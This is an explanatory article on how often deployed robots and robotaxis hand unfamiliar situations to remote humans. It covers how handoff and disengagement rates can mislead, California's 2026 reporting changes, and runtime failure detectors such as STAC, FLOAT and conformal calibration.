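# How often deployed robots hand unfamiliar situations to humans, and how that changes as they learn

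## Exceptions, handoffs and the learning loop

Many robots in warehouses and on public roads run on software trained on examples. They do most of their work alone, but when one meets a situation it cannot handle reliably, it often stops and passes the decision to a human, who usually helps remotely over the internet. This transfer of a decision or of control is called a handoff, though some companies call it an escalation. How often robots hand off largely determines how many of them one remote worker can look after.

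Engineers plan for handoffs because they do not expect training to cover everything. In the Stanford doctoral dissertation *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) argues that a deployed robot will eventually meet situations that make it behave wrongly, however large and varied its training data.

### One torn bag

In this invented example, a robot arm in a parcel warehouse lifts packages out of a heap with suction cups and sets them on a conveyor. The next item is a transparent plastic bag with a tear in it. Clear packaging is difficult for the cameras on such arms, as are shiny and matte black wrapping, according to Intel RealSense's *Plus One Robotics does the heavy lifting*. The steps that follow come from a working system that Suay, Majumdar and Grollman describe in *Robots Work, People Rule*, written for their employer, the warehouse-software company Plus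 One Robotics.

If air leaks through the tear and the suction cups fail to lift the bag, the software registers a failed pick. It can also stop before trying. Erik Nieves, the company's chief executive, told the trade magazine Robotics 24/7 that the system requests help whenever its confidence falls below a threshold. Kaipa, Kankanhalli-Nagendra and colleagues had already tried this on a two-armed robot in *Enhancing Robotic Unstructured Bin-Picking Performance by Enabling Remote Human Interventions* (2016). Their software scored how well it had recognized a part and estimated its position, and used the score to decide whether to go ahead or call a remote human.

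The system then queues a request for a remote worker, whom the company calls a crew chief, and includes the camera image that the robot's software worked from. The crew chief clicks a point on an intact stretch of plastic away from the tear. The software works out how to move the arm, which picks up the bag at that point. According to Suay and colleagues, the arm returns to autonomous work within 5 to 6 seconds.

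The system stores the data leading up to the request, the request itself, the answer and the successful pick, and engineers later use such records to update the model. The full loop is to detect, ask, answer, record and retrain. The answer arrives in seconds, but the retraining takes effect only when the company releases its next model, so if another torn bag turns up ten minutes later, the arm will probably stop again.

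### What the robot has learned, and where it may work

A learned policy is a trained model that turns a robot's sensor readings into actions. Agia describes the usual method for robot arms: human operators demonstrate a task many times, and engineers train a neural network to imitate them by turning camera images into motion commands. The warehouse system's software combines trained models with rules of thumb to find the packages in the image and work out which grips the arm can reach.

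In either design, the training examples are finite. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) writes them as pairs (x, y), where x is an input and y the right response to it. The pairs are drawn from a training distribution, P_train, which roughly describes which situations supplied the examples and how often each came up. Once the robot is at work, its inputs come from another distribution, P_test, which may not match P_train. Suppose that December brings many more transparent bags. The mix of inputs, p(x), has changed, but p(y | x), the right way to grip any given bag, has not. Statisticians call this covariate shift. A worn suction cup changes p(y | x) instead, because the bag looks the same but the old grip no longer holds it.

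The operating domain, by contrast, is the set of places, tasks and conditions in which the company has decided to let the robot work. For driverless cars the standard term is operational design domain. *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) describes remote help as something a car requests when its driving software reaches the edge of that domain. Once the car is back inside, it carries on alone. A robot can also need help well inside its domain. The arm in the torn-bag example was allowed to pick bags, but its training had included few or none like that one.

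### Unfamiliar is not the same as failed

A situation is out-of-distribution, or OOD, when it is so unlike the policy's training data that the policy's past performance is a poor guide to what it will do next. Sinha and colleagues point out that researchers have not generally agreed on a precise definition. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem by testing an image classifier on photographs brightened step by step. The classifier was right on 93.7% of the originals, and its accuracy at the next three brightness levels was 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. These figures don't identify the step at which the photographs became OOD.

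A robot can succeed in an OOD situation and fail in a familiar one. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at the Toyota Research Institute in which a two-armed robot learned to deal with a spilled drink. One arm sets the fallen cup upright, and the other takes a towel, wipes up the spill and puts the towel back. Every towel in the training data was white or gray. When the team laid out a green towel, one of the policies they trained completed the task in 26 of 50 runs. With familiar towels, the same policy failed in 9 of 50.

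Novelty clearly raised the failure rate, from 18% to 48%. But calling a human for every green towel and no white or gray one would have worked poorly on these hundred runs. It would have caused 26 false alarms, where the robot was about to succeed, and missed 9 failures. However, Xu and colleagues report that successful runs under unfamiliar conditions were often slow or jittery, and they suggest that such runs should perhaps count as failures.

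For counting handoffs, a better unit is the exception: a situation in deployment that the robot cannot reliably handle alone, whether or not its software notices. When the robot carries on through one without asking, that is a missed exception. Guérin and colleagues give a close relative of this idea an exact form for classifiers. If f(x) is the model's answer to an input x and Ω(x) is the correct answer, then the model's scope is the set

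D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

and software that watches the model ought to flag whatever lies outside that set. Robots need a looser version. Many different grips will lift a bag, so there is no single correct action at each instant, and small errors can build up over an attempt. Some policies also choose their actions partly at random, and can succeed and then fail with the same towel. The natural counterpart is a success rate. A situation s is an exception for a policy π if

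P(success | s, π) < r,

where r is the reliability that the company running the robot requires.

By this definition, whether a situation is an exception depends on the policy. In one simulated task, Xu and colleagues had a robot move a can from one bin to another and shifted its camera up 10 cm partway through. They tested two policies with different training objectives. The success rate fell from 98% to 95% for the diffusion policy and from 98% to 84% for the flow-matching policy. The shifted camera was equally unfamiliar to both, but if r is 90%, it was an exception only for the flow-matching policy. Retraining can also turn an exception into routine work, and a handoff count is meant to measure that change. A count of unfamiliar inputs would include many that need no human and miss the familiar ones that do.

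### Kinds of human help

An intervention is what the human does after a handoff, and it can be as small as one click. In Plus One Robotics' *A Day in the Life of a Crew Chief*, a worker sees a picture of an empty blue tote and clicks "Empty", which sends the arm on to the next tote. Operators can help cars in a similar way. In one design that Majstorović and colleagues review, the car has detected an object that may be harmless or may not exist. The operator draws a polygon around it on the screen, and the driving software then treats the area as free space or as an obstacle.

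An operator can also suggest a path. In waypoint guidance, the operator clicks a series of points on a map or camera image, and the car plans its own motion along them, deviating somewhat if its surroundings require it. In interactive path planning, the car's software computes several paths and the operator chooses one.

Answering a question and suggesting a path are both remote assistance, because the robot keeps control of its motion. This seems to be the usual arrangement for robotaxis. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on answers from seven US companies, found that remote staff give guidance, approvals or clarifications and generally do not steer, brake or accelerate. The companies also assured the office that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Markey's staff doubt this, citing a federal investigation which found that a Waymo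 car passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker.

In teleoperation, a human directly controls the robot's motion from a distance. For a car, the operator typically uses a steering wheel, pedals and a video feed. Tesla told Senator Markey's office that its remote staff can take over a vehicle and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. Usage of the term varies, and Majstorović and colleagues apply it to every kind of remote help. If the operator supplies both a path and the speed along it and the car only follows, the case is borderline, but they class it as remote driving because the human has taken over all of the perception and planning.

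Some exceptions need a person on the spot. A ripped suction cup, for example, can't be fixed remotely. Plus One Robotics' *Robots work. People rule* describes the crew chief noticing the problem and contacting the maintenance staff. According to Suay and colleagues, sending a worker to the robot takes minutes or longer. A five-minute visit takes as much human time as 50 answers of six seconds each.

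### Who starts the handoff

With the torn bag, the robot's software started the handoff. A person watching the robot can also start one by stepping in unprompted. Researchers call the first kind robot-gated and the second human-gated, and *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) sorts training methods the same way. In human-gated methods, an expert watches the robot and takes over when it gets into danger or starts repeating itself. In robot-gated methods, a rule in the software triggers the handoff, for instance when the variance among the policy's proposed actions is high.

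A robot can request a handoff only if its software recognizes that it is in difficulty. Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems*, claim only that driving systems can "often" detect difficult cases themselves. A person watching the robot can step in without a request, but has to watch constantly. People tire and cannot effectively watch several robots at once, which is the reason Robohub's *Interactive fleet learning* (2023) gives for having robots request help on demand in fleets with ten or more robots per human. Real systems combine the two approaches. The crew chief who spots a ripped suction cup may be acting on something the robot never reported, and a count of the robot's own requests would leave that intervention out.

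### The expectation

Companies that pay people to resolve exceptions generally hope to need fewer people per robot over time. Nieves expects that once a new model has learned from past interventions, the robots will be less likely to request help with the same types of package. Symbotic, in *Teleoperations*, says that the staff who remotely recover its warehouse robots from errors also help to train the models that run them. In Robohub's account, all the robots in a fleet share one policy, so each can learn from the others' mistakes, and the amount of human supervision should taper off. The academic work behind this idea includes a family of methods descended from DAgger (dataset aggregation), which adds human corrections to the training data.

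## What a handoff rate measures

A robot's handoff rate should fall if the robot learns from the answers humans give it, but the rate can also fall when the robot has learned nothing. The rate also depends on the software that decides when to ask for help, and a company can lower the rate by adjusting that software without making the robot any more capable.

### Three numbers behind the rate

Take the parcel-lifting arm again, and treat each pick as one chance to ask for help. Three numbers then determine how often it asks:

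- e, the share of picks that are exceptions
- d, the share of those exceptions in which the arm requests help
- f, the false alarm rate, meaning the share of ordinary picks in which the arm requests help anyway

The values of d and f depend on the runtime monitor, the software that watches the policy while it runs and raises an alarm when it looks unreliable. The number of handoffs per pick is

rate = e·d + (1 − e)·f.

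The term e·d covers the exceptions that reach a human, and (1 − e)·f covers the false alarms. Missed exceptions are e·(1 − d) of all picks and do not count toward the rate.

Suppose that 2% of picks are exceptions, that the monitor catches 90% of them, and that it raises a false alarm on 3% of ordinary picks. In 1,000 picks, the arm requests help with 18 of the 20 exceptions and about 29 of the 980 ordinary picks. The crew chiefs therefore receive about 47 requests, most of them unnecessary, and no request for the other 2 exceptions.

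Suppose retraining halves the exceptions to 1% and the monitor doesn't change. Per 1,000 picks, the arm now hands off 9 of its 10 exceptions and about 30 ordinary picks, or about 39 in total. The crew chiefs receive only 18% fewer requests, even though exceptions fell by half. Even a perfect policy would produce 30 handoffs per 1,000 picks, because the monitor would still flag ordinary picks at rate f, which only a better monitor can lower.

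If the engineers instead leave the policy alone and make the monitor less sensitive, so that d drops to 60% and f to 1%, the arm hands off 12 exceptions and about 10 ordinary picks. That total of about 22 is less than half the original number of handoffs, but the arm is no better at picking and now misses 8 exceptions instead of 2.

| Per 1,000 picks | Handoffs | Real exceptions caught | False alarms | Missed exceptions |
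|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 47 | 18 | 29 | 2 |
| Better policy, same monitor | 39 | 9 | 30 | 1 |
| Same policy, looser monitor | 22 | 12 | 10 | 8 |

So a falling handoff rate alone does not show that a robot has become more capable. Tracking the share of handoffs that were justified alongside the rate doesn't help much. That share starts at 38%, drops to 23% when the policy improves, and rises to 55% when the engineers loosen the monitor. A manager who saw only the rate and this share would prefer the looser monitor on both.

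The number of missed exceptions would reveal the problem, but counting them takes a lot of work. A human has looked at every handoff, so the company can sort the real exceptions from the false alarms. To find missed exceptions, someone has to check the picks that the arm didn't hand off. At the starting point, about one in 480 of these is a missed exception, so a reviewer would have to check nearly 5,000 to find ten. Some missed exceptions are discovered without a review because they result in dropped or damaged parcels.

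On the road, the police or a regulator may uncover missed exceptions. In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways because they had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. In one incident three cars entered a closed section of U.S. Route 101. Waymo had already recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June, after its software failed to recognize ramp closures and construction zones. If the cars drove in without asking for help, these were missed exceptions, and a count of Waymo's handoffs would not include them.

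### Choosing a unit

The arm's rate is per pick. A car makes no picks, so analysts have to divide its handoffs by miles or by hours, and a rate per mile also depends on the car's speed. If a monitor checks the driving software once a second and raises a false alarm in one check out of 10,000, it raises one every 2.8 hours at any speed. That is one every 28 miles in city traffic at 10 miles per hour, and one every 167 miles on a freeway at 60 miles per hour. A company could therefore cut its false alarms per mile to a sixth by moving its cars from city streets to the freeway, with no change to the software.

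The simplest handoff rate counts every request for help, since the software can log each one. But some requests lapse before anyone responds, as when a delivery robot asks for help with a blocked sidewalk and the crowd then moves on, so a company may prefer to count only the requests that a human answers. Neither count measures how long the help takes. To track that, a company can measure the share of operating time that the robot spends waiting for help or receiving it, or the minutes of human work per robot-hour.

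Requests can be very short. Allison Drutchas, the lawyer who leads Waymo's regulatory compliance for autonomous vehicles, described one kind to a California Assembly committee on June 8, 2026. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Transportation* (2026), when a car classifies a road as closed, it may send a request for a remote assistant to confirm the closure. The assistant usually responds in a few seconds and then returns to a pool to wait for a request from another car. If the car had identified the closure correctly and would have acted correctly without help, the request was a false alarm by the definition used here, though Waymo may reasonably think the extra caution is worth a few seconds of someone's time.

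The measures can move in opposite directions. In an invented example, a company retrains its delivery robots to stop asking easy questions. The average answer then takes a human 40 seconds, up from 10, because only the harder questions remain. The company also hires more staff, so the average wait before someone starts on a request falls from 20 seconds to 10. Requests that lapse do so almost at once, so they take negligible time.

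| Per hour of robot operation | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 10 | 4 |
| Requests a human answers | 6 | 3 |
| Share of time waiting for or receiving help | 5.0% | 4.2% |
| Minutes of human work | 1 | 2 |

The company could truthfully announce that requests have fallen by 60% and that its robots spend less time stuck. But each robot now takes up twice as much human work, which is a worse result if the aim was to have one person look after more robots. Requests can also go up while human minutes go down, if the company lets its robots ask more quick confirmation questions to prevent long rescues.

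Human minutes come closest to measuring the cost of supervision, but the total depends on whose minutes the company counts. If a remote worker covers 20 robots, the company pays for three minutes of work per robot-hour, even if the worker spends only one of them answering requests. People outside the company also do some of the work. Patrick Rabbitt, deputy chief of the San Francisco Fire Department, told the same hearing that his crews responded 284 times in 2025 to passengers who had fallen asleep in autonomous cars. Waymo said that its staff first try to wake the passenger by phoning, speaking into the car and turning up the music. In 277 of the 284 cases, firefighters woke the passenger, who then left without going to a hospital. These calls kept fire units out of service for 113 hours, or about 24 minutes per call.

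### California's disengagement reports

For years the public figure closest to a handoff rate for self-driving cars came from California. In 2014 the state's DMV drew up its first rules for testing them on public roads. Companies would have to log when and why the self-driving function shut off during tests, according to Autoblog's *No sleeping in your autonomous car, warns California* (2014). An early set of logs showed that human drivers took over Google's cars 341 times in 15 months, according to Collision Repair Magazine's *New regulations say driverless cars need a driver capable of taking control* (2016).

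The official term for such an event was a disengagement. *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, defined it as a deactivation of the autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safe operation required the deactivation. With a test driver aboard, the second condition meant that the driver had to take manual control immediately. Each year, companies reported how many miles their test cars had driven autonomously, and when and why the cars had disengaged.

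These reports contained almost nothing about remote assistance, because a car that receives advice and keeps driving itself has not left autonomous mode, so there is no disengagement to report. They also covered only cars on testing permits. A company did not have to report disengagements from a robotaxi service it ran under a deployment permit (California Assembly Transportation Committee, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, 2026). This excluded a lot of driving. By the committee's count, Waymo's cars covered 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and September 2025, over half of them with passengers aboard. Waymo's disengagement figures for 2025 are based on 3.3 million test miles.

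A 2024 California bill would have required disengagement reports during deployment as well as testing. Matt Broad, who represents the Teamsters union in Sacramento, told the June hearing that the governor vetoed it.

Journalists and campaigners usually divided the miles by the disengagements and ranked the companies. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog did so with the 2025 data, the last set before the rules changed. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* (2026) gives these figures:

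| Company | Test miles in 2025 | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Zoox averaged about three times as many miles per disengagement as Waymo and more than 90 times as many as Nuro, but several things other than the quality of the software can produce gaps this large. Chance is probably not one of them. Zoox had only 20 disengagements, but if they occurred independently, its true average is probably between about 39,000 and 99,000 miles, still well above Waymo's.

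The test driver acts as a kind of monitor, with their own d and f. A company that tells its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt will have many disengagements, most of them false alarms, while one that tells them to wait will have few, even if its cars are no better. The companies also had to judge which takeovers were necessary for safe operation. The DMV later described the old reporting duty as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. That is broader than the definition in the regulations, so the companies probably didn't all interpret the definition the same way either.

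The disengagement rate also depends on the roads. At the June hearing, Scott Moura, who directs the Institute of Transportation Studies at the University of California, Berkeley, warned against assessing freeway trucks and city cars in the same way, partly because trucks accumulate miles much faster. He was talking about safety in general, but his point also applies to disengagements.

Even one company's figures from year to year can mislead. Nuro averaged 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 and 646 in 2025, which Consumer Watchdog presented as a sharp decline. Suppose a company does 90% of its driving on quiet streets, where its cars disengage once every 10,000 miles, and the rest downtown, where they disengage once every 1,000 miles. Its cars average about 5,300 miles per disengagement. If the company halves the disengagement rate in both settings the next year but does 80% of its driving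 downtown, the average drops to about 2,400 miles. Nuro's figures could reflect worse software, harder roads or more cautious test drivers, and the totals don't separate these causes.

### Why the DMV dropped them

The DMV removed the requirement in rules it adopted on April 28, 2026. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains why. Companies had told the department that disengagements often happen for discretionary or routine reasons, particularly when a test driver is aboard, and don't necessarily indicate that the driving system failed. They argued that system failures and stranded cars are more directly related to safety. The DMV agreed and concluded that disengagement reporting had not provided meaningful safety insights.

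The argument came from the industry that had to file the reports, and the department notes that companies collectively opposed expanding them. It still seems broadly right as a criticism of the measure. The old count mixed e·d with (1 − e)·f in proportions that varied by company and that no outsider could work out.

However, some useful information was lost with the disengagement reports. A flawed count can still show a trend if a company tests on roughly the same kinds of roads and gives its drivers roughly the same instructions over time, and the reports gave both the total and the reason for each disengagement. When California was preparing to allow tests without a driver, Consumer Watchdog called crash and disengagement reports "a window into the state of self-driving technology", in a statement carried by Automotive Testing Technology International. The group wanted companies to keep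 disclosing this information once the public was using their cars.

### What companies report now

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists system failures, vehicle immobilizations and hard braking as the new safety metrics. Companies must also report miles traveled and must now report crashes in deployment as well as testing.

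A system failure is a malfunction or degradation that prevents the car from reliably doing its share of the driving. The company reports it when a test driver takes over in response. Each report gives the time, place and cause, such as software, hardware, weather, construction or the actions of other road users. Of the new measures, this one comes closest to counting the exceptions that a human caught, with false alarms removed. It still depends on the company's judgment. If a test driver takes the wheel as the car nears a row of traffic cones, the company has to decide whether the software was failing or the driver was just being careful.

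An immobilization occurs when a driverless car stops in an active traffic lane and cannot continue, so someone must retrieve it or drive it away, either at the scene or remotely. The company reports how many minutes the car stood there, what the company tried before a human moved it, and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle. Hard braking means that a car slows by at least 3 meters per second, decelerating at more than 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. Companies report hard braking only for cars on testing permits.

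The DMV gave companies 120 days from the effective date to set up the new reports, so the requirement began in late August 2026. The figures can't yet show a trend, and they can't extend the old series because the definitions are new.

They also won't show how often cars request remote assistance. The rules treat remote driving and remote assistance separately, and of the two, only remote driving can make a stop count as an immobilization. Suppose a robotaxi stands in a traffic lane for ten minutes until a remote assistant suggests a way around an obstacle, and the car then drives off by itself. It needed human help and held up traffic, but the stop isn't an immobilization under the definition. A company that gets better at freeing its cars through remote assistance will report fewer immobilizations, even if its remote assistants are busier than before.

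San Francisco's power cut of December 20, 2025 shows how much this could leave out. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more while traffic signals were dark, and emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, but the cars ultimately completed their trips and returned to their depot. At the June hearing, the committee's chair, Lori Wilson, asked whether a company would have to report such an event under the new rules. Renée Gibson of the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association read out the definition of an immobilization and said the answer would depend on how the regulator interpreted it. When Wilson pressed her about cars that stop for a while and need no retrieval, Gibson said she would have to check the text. Under the definition as the committee summarizes it, most of those stops probably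 wouldn't count.

Miguel Acosta, who heads the DMV's autonomous vehicles branch, told the hearing that the new rules require companies to explain how they assign requests to remote assistants and how they set staffing levels, and to give the department information on response times. He did not mention any duty to report the number of requests, a figure that companies declined to give Senator Markey's office.

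None of the invited witnesses at the hearing asked to bring back miles per disengagement. Elise Sanguinetti, speaking for the Consumer Attorneys of California, listed disengagement reporting among the aims that the new rules shared with the vetoed bill, although the rules had abolished it. She and Broad objected to secrecy. Broad said that companies now report only to the regulator and that "the public cannot see the data". Sanguinetti said that the regulations don't provide for public access, and that without it injured people would face the same long court battles for information as before.

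Moura welcomed the new metrics as more informative, because some of them may give early warning of a serious crash. He also wanted the data published. He said researchers had used the old reports in peer-reviewed work, although it was hard to draw definite conclusions from them. Wilson noted that the earlier, more limited data had been public, and said she would ask the DMV whether the much larger new set would be too.

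## Detecting situations outside the training data

Most runtime monitors compute a score that should rise as the policy becomes less reliable, and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Loosening a monitor, as the engineers did with the parcel arm, means raising this threshold. But if runs that are about to fail get the same scores as runs that are about to succeed, no threshold can separate them, so much of the research has gone into finding better scores.

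### Disagreement among copies of the policy

One way to score unfamiliarity is to train several copies of the policy on the same demonstrations, each from a different random starting point. Each copy outputs an action at every step, and the score is the variance among those actions. The copies learn nearly the same response to situations with many similar examples in the training data, but they tend to output different grips for a torn bag unlike anything in that data.

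This ensemble method needs no examples of failure, but engineers have to train and run several networks instead of one. Xu and colleagues left ensembles out of their tests of failure detectors partly for that reason. Diffusion policies allow a substitute that requires training only one policy. They turn random noise into a plan of action, so the software can draw several plans for the same camera image and measure how much they differ. But the plans may also differ for a harmless reason, such as a bag having several good places to grip.

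A more serious weakness is that the copies can all produce the same wrong action. In *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2025) used 50 demonstrations to teach a robot arm to wipe a marker line off a whiteboard in a straight stroke. The human teacher then switched to a zigzag. A monitor based on the spread of three sampled plans requested only slightly more help than before. Zhao and colleagues suspect this was because the demonstrations varied little while the sponge was on the board. As with the worn suction cup, the right response had changed but the camera image had not, and the policy's own plans could not reveal the change.

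### Distance from the training data

Before a policy chooses an action, it converts the camera images and the robot's position into a long list of numbers, its internal features. A monitor can store the features of the training data and measure how far the current ones lie from them. The Mahalanobis distance does this with a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. For a current feature vector x, the distance is

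d = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

Dividing by the covariance puts the features on a common scale, so a deviation of 5 counts much more in a feature that usually varies by 1 than in one that usually varies by 10.

Ingelhag, Munkeby and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training*, tried this on a robot that scoops rice from one bowl into another. They trained five policies, ran each for ten 45-second trials, and afterwards computed the distances from the recordings, using 1,056 features per observation. The weakest policy, trained on only 20 demonstrations, had the highest average distance. In one trial, its spoon strayed outside the target bowl and the robot got stuck. The distance peaked at about 160, while the best policy stayed below 100 throughout the same trial.

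The distance was less informative about smaller differences in policy quality. The best policy moved 49.2 grams of rice per trial and the next best moved 41.0, but their distances looked similar. The distance also peaked when a sudden stop shook the camera. The team set no alarm threshold, and a human operator decided when to take over, so the experiment did not measure the rate of false alarms or missed exceptions.

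A single mean and covariance also describe the training data as one oval cloud. If a robot has learned to handle boxes and bags, and their features form two separate clusters, an object halfway between them would score as familiar even though the robot has never handled anything like it. A density model can learn a more complicated shape. Xu and colleagues built one called logpZO, which works as follows:

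1. Engineers collect observations from successful runs only.
2. They train a network to convert those observations into random noise that follows a bell curve.
3. During a run, the software passes the current observation through the network. A familiar observation should come out looking like ordinary noise, and an unfamiliar one with unusually large values.
4. The score is the sum of the squares of those values. If Z is the output, its probability density is proportional to exp(−½‖Z‖²), so a high score means a low density.

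In simulation, the logpZO score ranked first more often than any of the eight others that Xu and colleagues tested, and it took 0.04 seconds or less per step. It sometimes responded more to whether the gripper was open or closed than to the camera images. It also uses only the latest two observations, so it has no record of whether the robot has been trying the same thing for half a minute.

Both methods measure unfamiliarity, but a robot may handle an unfamiliar object well, as the green towel example showed. Both also depend on the policy's features. If a tear in a plastic bag barely changes those features, the methods will rate the torn bag about as familiar as an intact one.

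### Plans that contradict each other

A diffusion policy typically plans a short sequence of actions, carries out the first part and then plans again. If each plan covers 16 steps and the arm replans after 8, the old plan and the new one both cover the next 8 steps. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia et al., 2024) introduced STAC (statistical temporal action consistency), which compares the two plans over those shared steps.

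Each time the robot replans, the software draws a batch of plans from the policy and measures the statistical distance between this batch and the previous one over the steps they share. It adds up these distances during the run and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. Agia reasons that a policy that plans ahead implicitly predicts how the world will respond. In familiar situations the prediction is accurate, so the new plan continues the old one. When the prediction is wrong, the plans start to conflict.

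STAC needs no failed runs or extra network, but it needs many samples. Xu and colleagues drew 256 plans per step, which took 1.45 seconds, and they left STAC out of their tests on real robots because it was too slow. In simulation, it usually raised an alarm only after a successful run would have finished.

STAC also misses a robot that fails consistently. An arm that keeps returning to the same leaking spot on a bag makes plans that are consistent with one another. The 2024 system Sentinel therefore runs STAC alongside a second monitor that checks whether the robot is making progress on the task.

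### Judging where the run is heading

Sentinel's second monitor is a vision-language model, a general-purpose model that takes images and text and answers in text. The software gives it camera images from the run and asks whether the robot is making progress on its task. The model needs no examples of this robot failing, because it relies on general knowledge from its training. That knowledge may not cover suction cups and parcel bags, and a slow leak may not be visible in an image. These models are also slow. In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) timed Robometer, a four-billion-parameter model that estimates task progress from robot videos, at 0.55 seconds per estimate on a workstation graphics card.

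An earlier approach, described in *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (Liu, Dass and colleagues, 2023), tried to predict failures. The team trained a dynamics model to predict the robot's next features from its current features and a proposed action. By alternating between the policy and this model, the software simulated 200 possible futures, each ten steps long. It first checked how far these futures were from the demonstrations. If they were close enough, a classifier assessed whether they resembled the start of a failure. The team trained the classifier on the moments just before humans stepped in, so they didn't have to let the robot fail. The software requested help only if several recent states were flagged, which reduced false alarms.

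In the third round of deployment, the robot and its human helper together packed coffee pods successfully 92.5% of the time, against 57.5% with an earlier ensemble-based method, at a similar number of interventions. But the monitor identified the timing of failures only roughly. When Liu and colleagues compared the steps it flagged with the steps a human had labeled as failures, the steps marked by both made up between a fifth and a third of all steps marked by either on the four tasks. The three methods they compared it with did worse. The approach also needs a first round in which a human watches everything. And since the dynamics model learns from the same experience as the policy, its predictions are probably least accurate in unfamiliar situations.

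*SAFE* (2025) monitors vision-language-action models (VLAs), large policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output motions. A small network reads the VLA's internal features, rather than imagined futures, and outputs a single score for how likely the run is to fail. The idea is that signs of trouble in these features look similar across tasks, so the monitor should also work on tasks it has not seen. Training it requires both successful and failed runs, and failed runs become harder to collect as the policy improves.

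### FLOAT: comparing whole runs

Most of these scores are based on a single moment or a short stretch of time. FLOAT compares everything the robot has done so far in a run with complete human demonstrations. Yu, Lv and colleagues built it for the multi-robot system in *ARMADA* (2025), whose robots called on humans less often as training went on.

The comparison uses optimal transport, a mathematical method for matching two collections at the lowest total cost. Suppose a demonstration has m steps and the current run has k steps so far. Each demonstration step gets a weight of 1/m and each run step a weight of 1/k, so both sides add up to 1. The software then assigns weights w_ij, which say how much of demonstration step i it matches with run step j, to minimize

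λ = Σ_i Σ_j w_ij · c_ij,

where c_ij is the mismatch between the policy's features at the two steps. All the weight on both sides has to be used.

With two steps on each side, every step has a weight of ½. Suppose the mismatch is 0.1 between the two first steps, 0.2 between the two second steps, and 0.7 and 0.8 for the crossed pairs. Matching the steps in order gives a weighted mismatch of ½·0.1 + ½·0.2 = 0.15, while crossing them gives 0.75, so the software uses the in-order matching. It repeats the calculation for every demonstration and takes the lowest result as the alarm score. The score therefore rises only if the robot strays from all the demonstrated ways of doing the task.

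The threshold is a percentile of the scores from successful runs. Yu and colleagues also describe adjusting it during operation. It should go down after a missed failure and up after a false alarm, but their rule as written does the opposite in both cases, which is probably a slip in the text.

The team tested FLOAT on a real robot arm with four tasks: pouring marbles into a bowl, hanging a mug on a holder, putting a mango in a drawer and folding a towel. The policy for each task started from 50 human demonstrations. Each task had three rounds of trials, and the team retrained the policy between rounds. In each round, they used 30 trials to set the detector's threshold, then fixed it and ran 30 more to test the detector, for a total of 90 test trials per task and 360 in all.

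Yu and colleagues report an average accuracy of nearly 95% across the four tasks, more than 20% above STAC, the best earlier detector in their comparison. They calculate accuracy by averaging the share of failed runs that set off an alarm and the share of successful runs that did not. LogpZO did badly because it flagged many successful runs. Adding STAC's alarms to FLOAT's made little difference.

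The 95% warrants some caution, partly because the team that designed FLOAT also ran the rival detectors it was compared with. In a second comparison in the same paper, FLOAT scores 94.5% on the marbles but only 80.2% on the mug. If those figures come from the same trials as the 95%, the four-task average could not exceed 93.7% even with perfect scores on the mango and the towel. Each stage also has only 30 test runs. If 10 of them fail, missing one failure lowers that stage's accuracy by five percentage points.

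In one trial, FLOAT raised a false alarm when the robot spent a long time trying to grasp the mug but eventually hung it up. Such a delay raises the cost of matching the run to the demonstrations. If a robot hovers over a mug for 60% of its run, compared with 20% in the demonstrations, two thirds of the hovering has to be matched to demonstration steps in which the robot was doing something else. In another trial, FLOAT reacted late to a subtle early mistake because a few bad steps change the total cost only slightly.

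The method also can't score a new task until someone has demonstrated it. But it needs no failed runs, and it is fast enough for practical use. With more than 1,000 demonstrations, it ran faster than the policy itself.

### Choosing the threshold with conformal calibration

Engineers could set any of these thresholds by trial and error. Conformal calibration is more principled and gives a mathematical bound on the false alarm rate.

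Engineers first run the robot until they have n successful runs that played no part in training the monitor. They record the highest score in each run and sort these from lowest to highest. To keep false alarms to a share α of successful runs, they set the threshold at the score in position

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 runs and α = 5%, this is the 95th lowest score.

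The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that all orderings of the old and new runs are equally likely. The new run's score is then equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 100 runs. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, which has a probability of 5%. The argument holds for any score and any policy, whatever the shape of the distribution.

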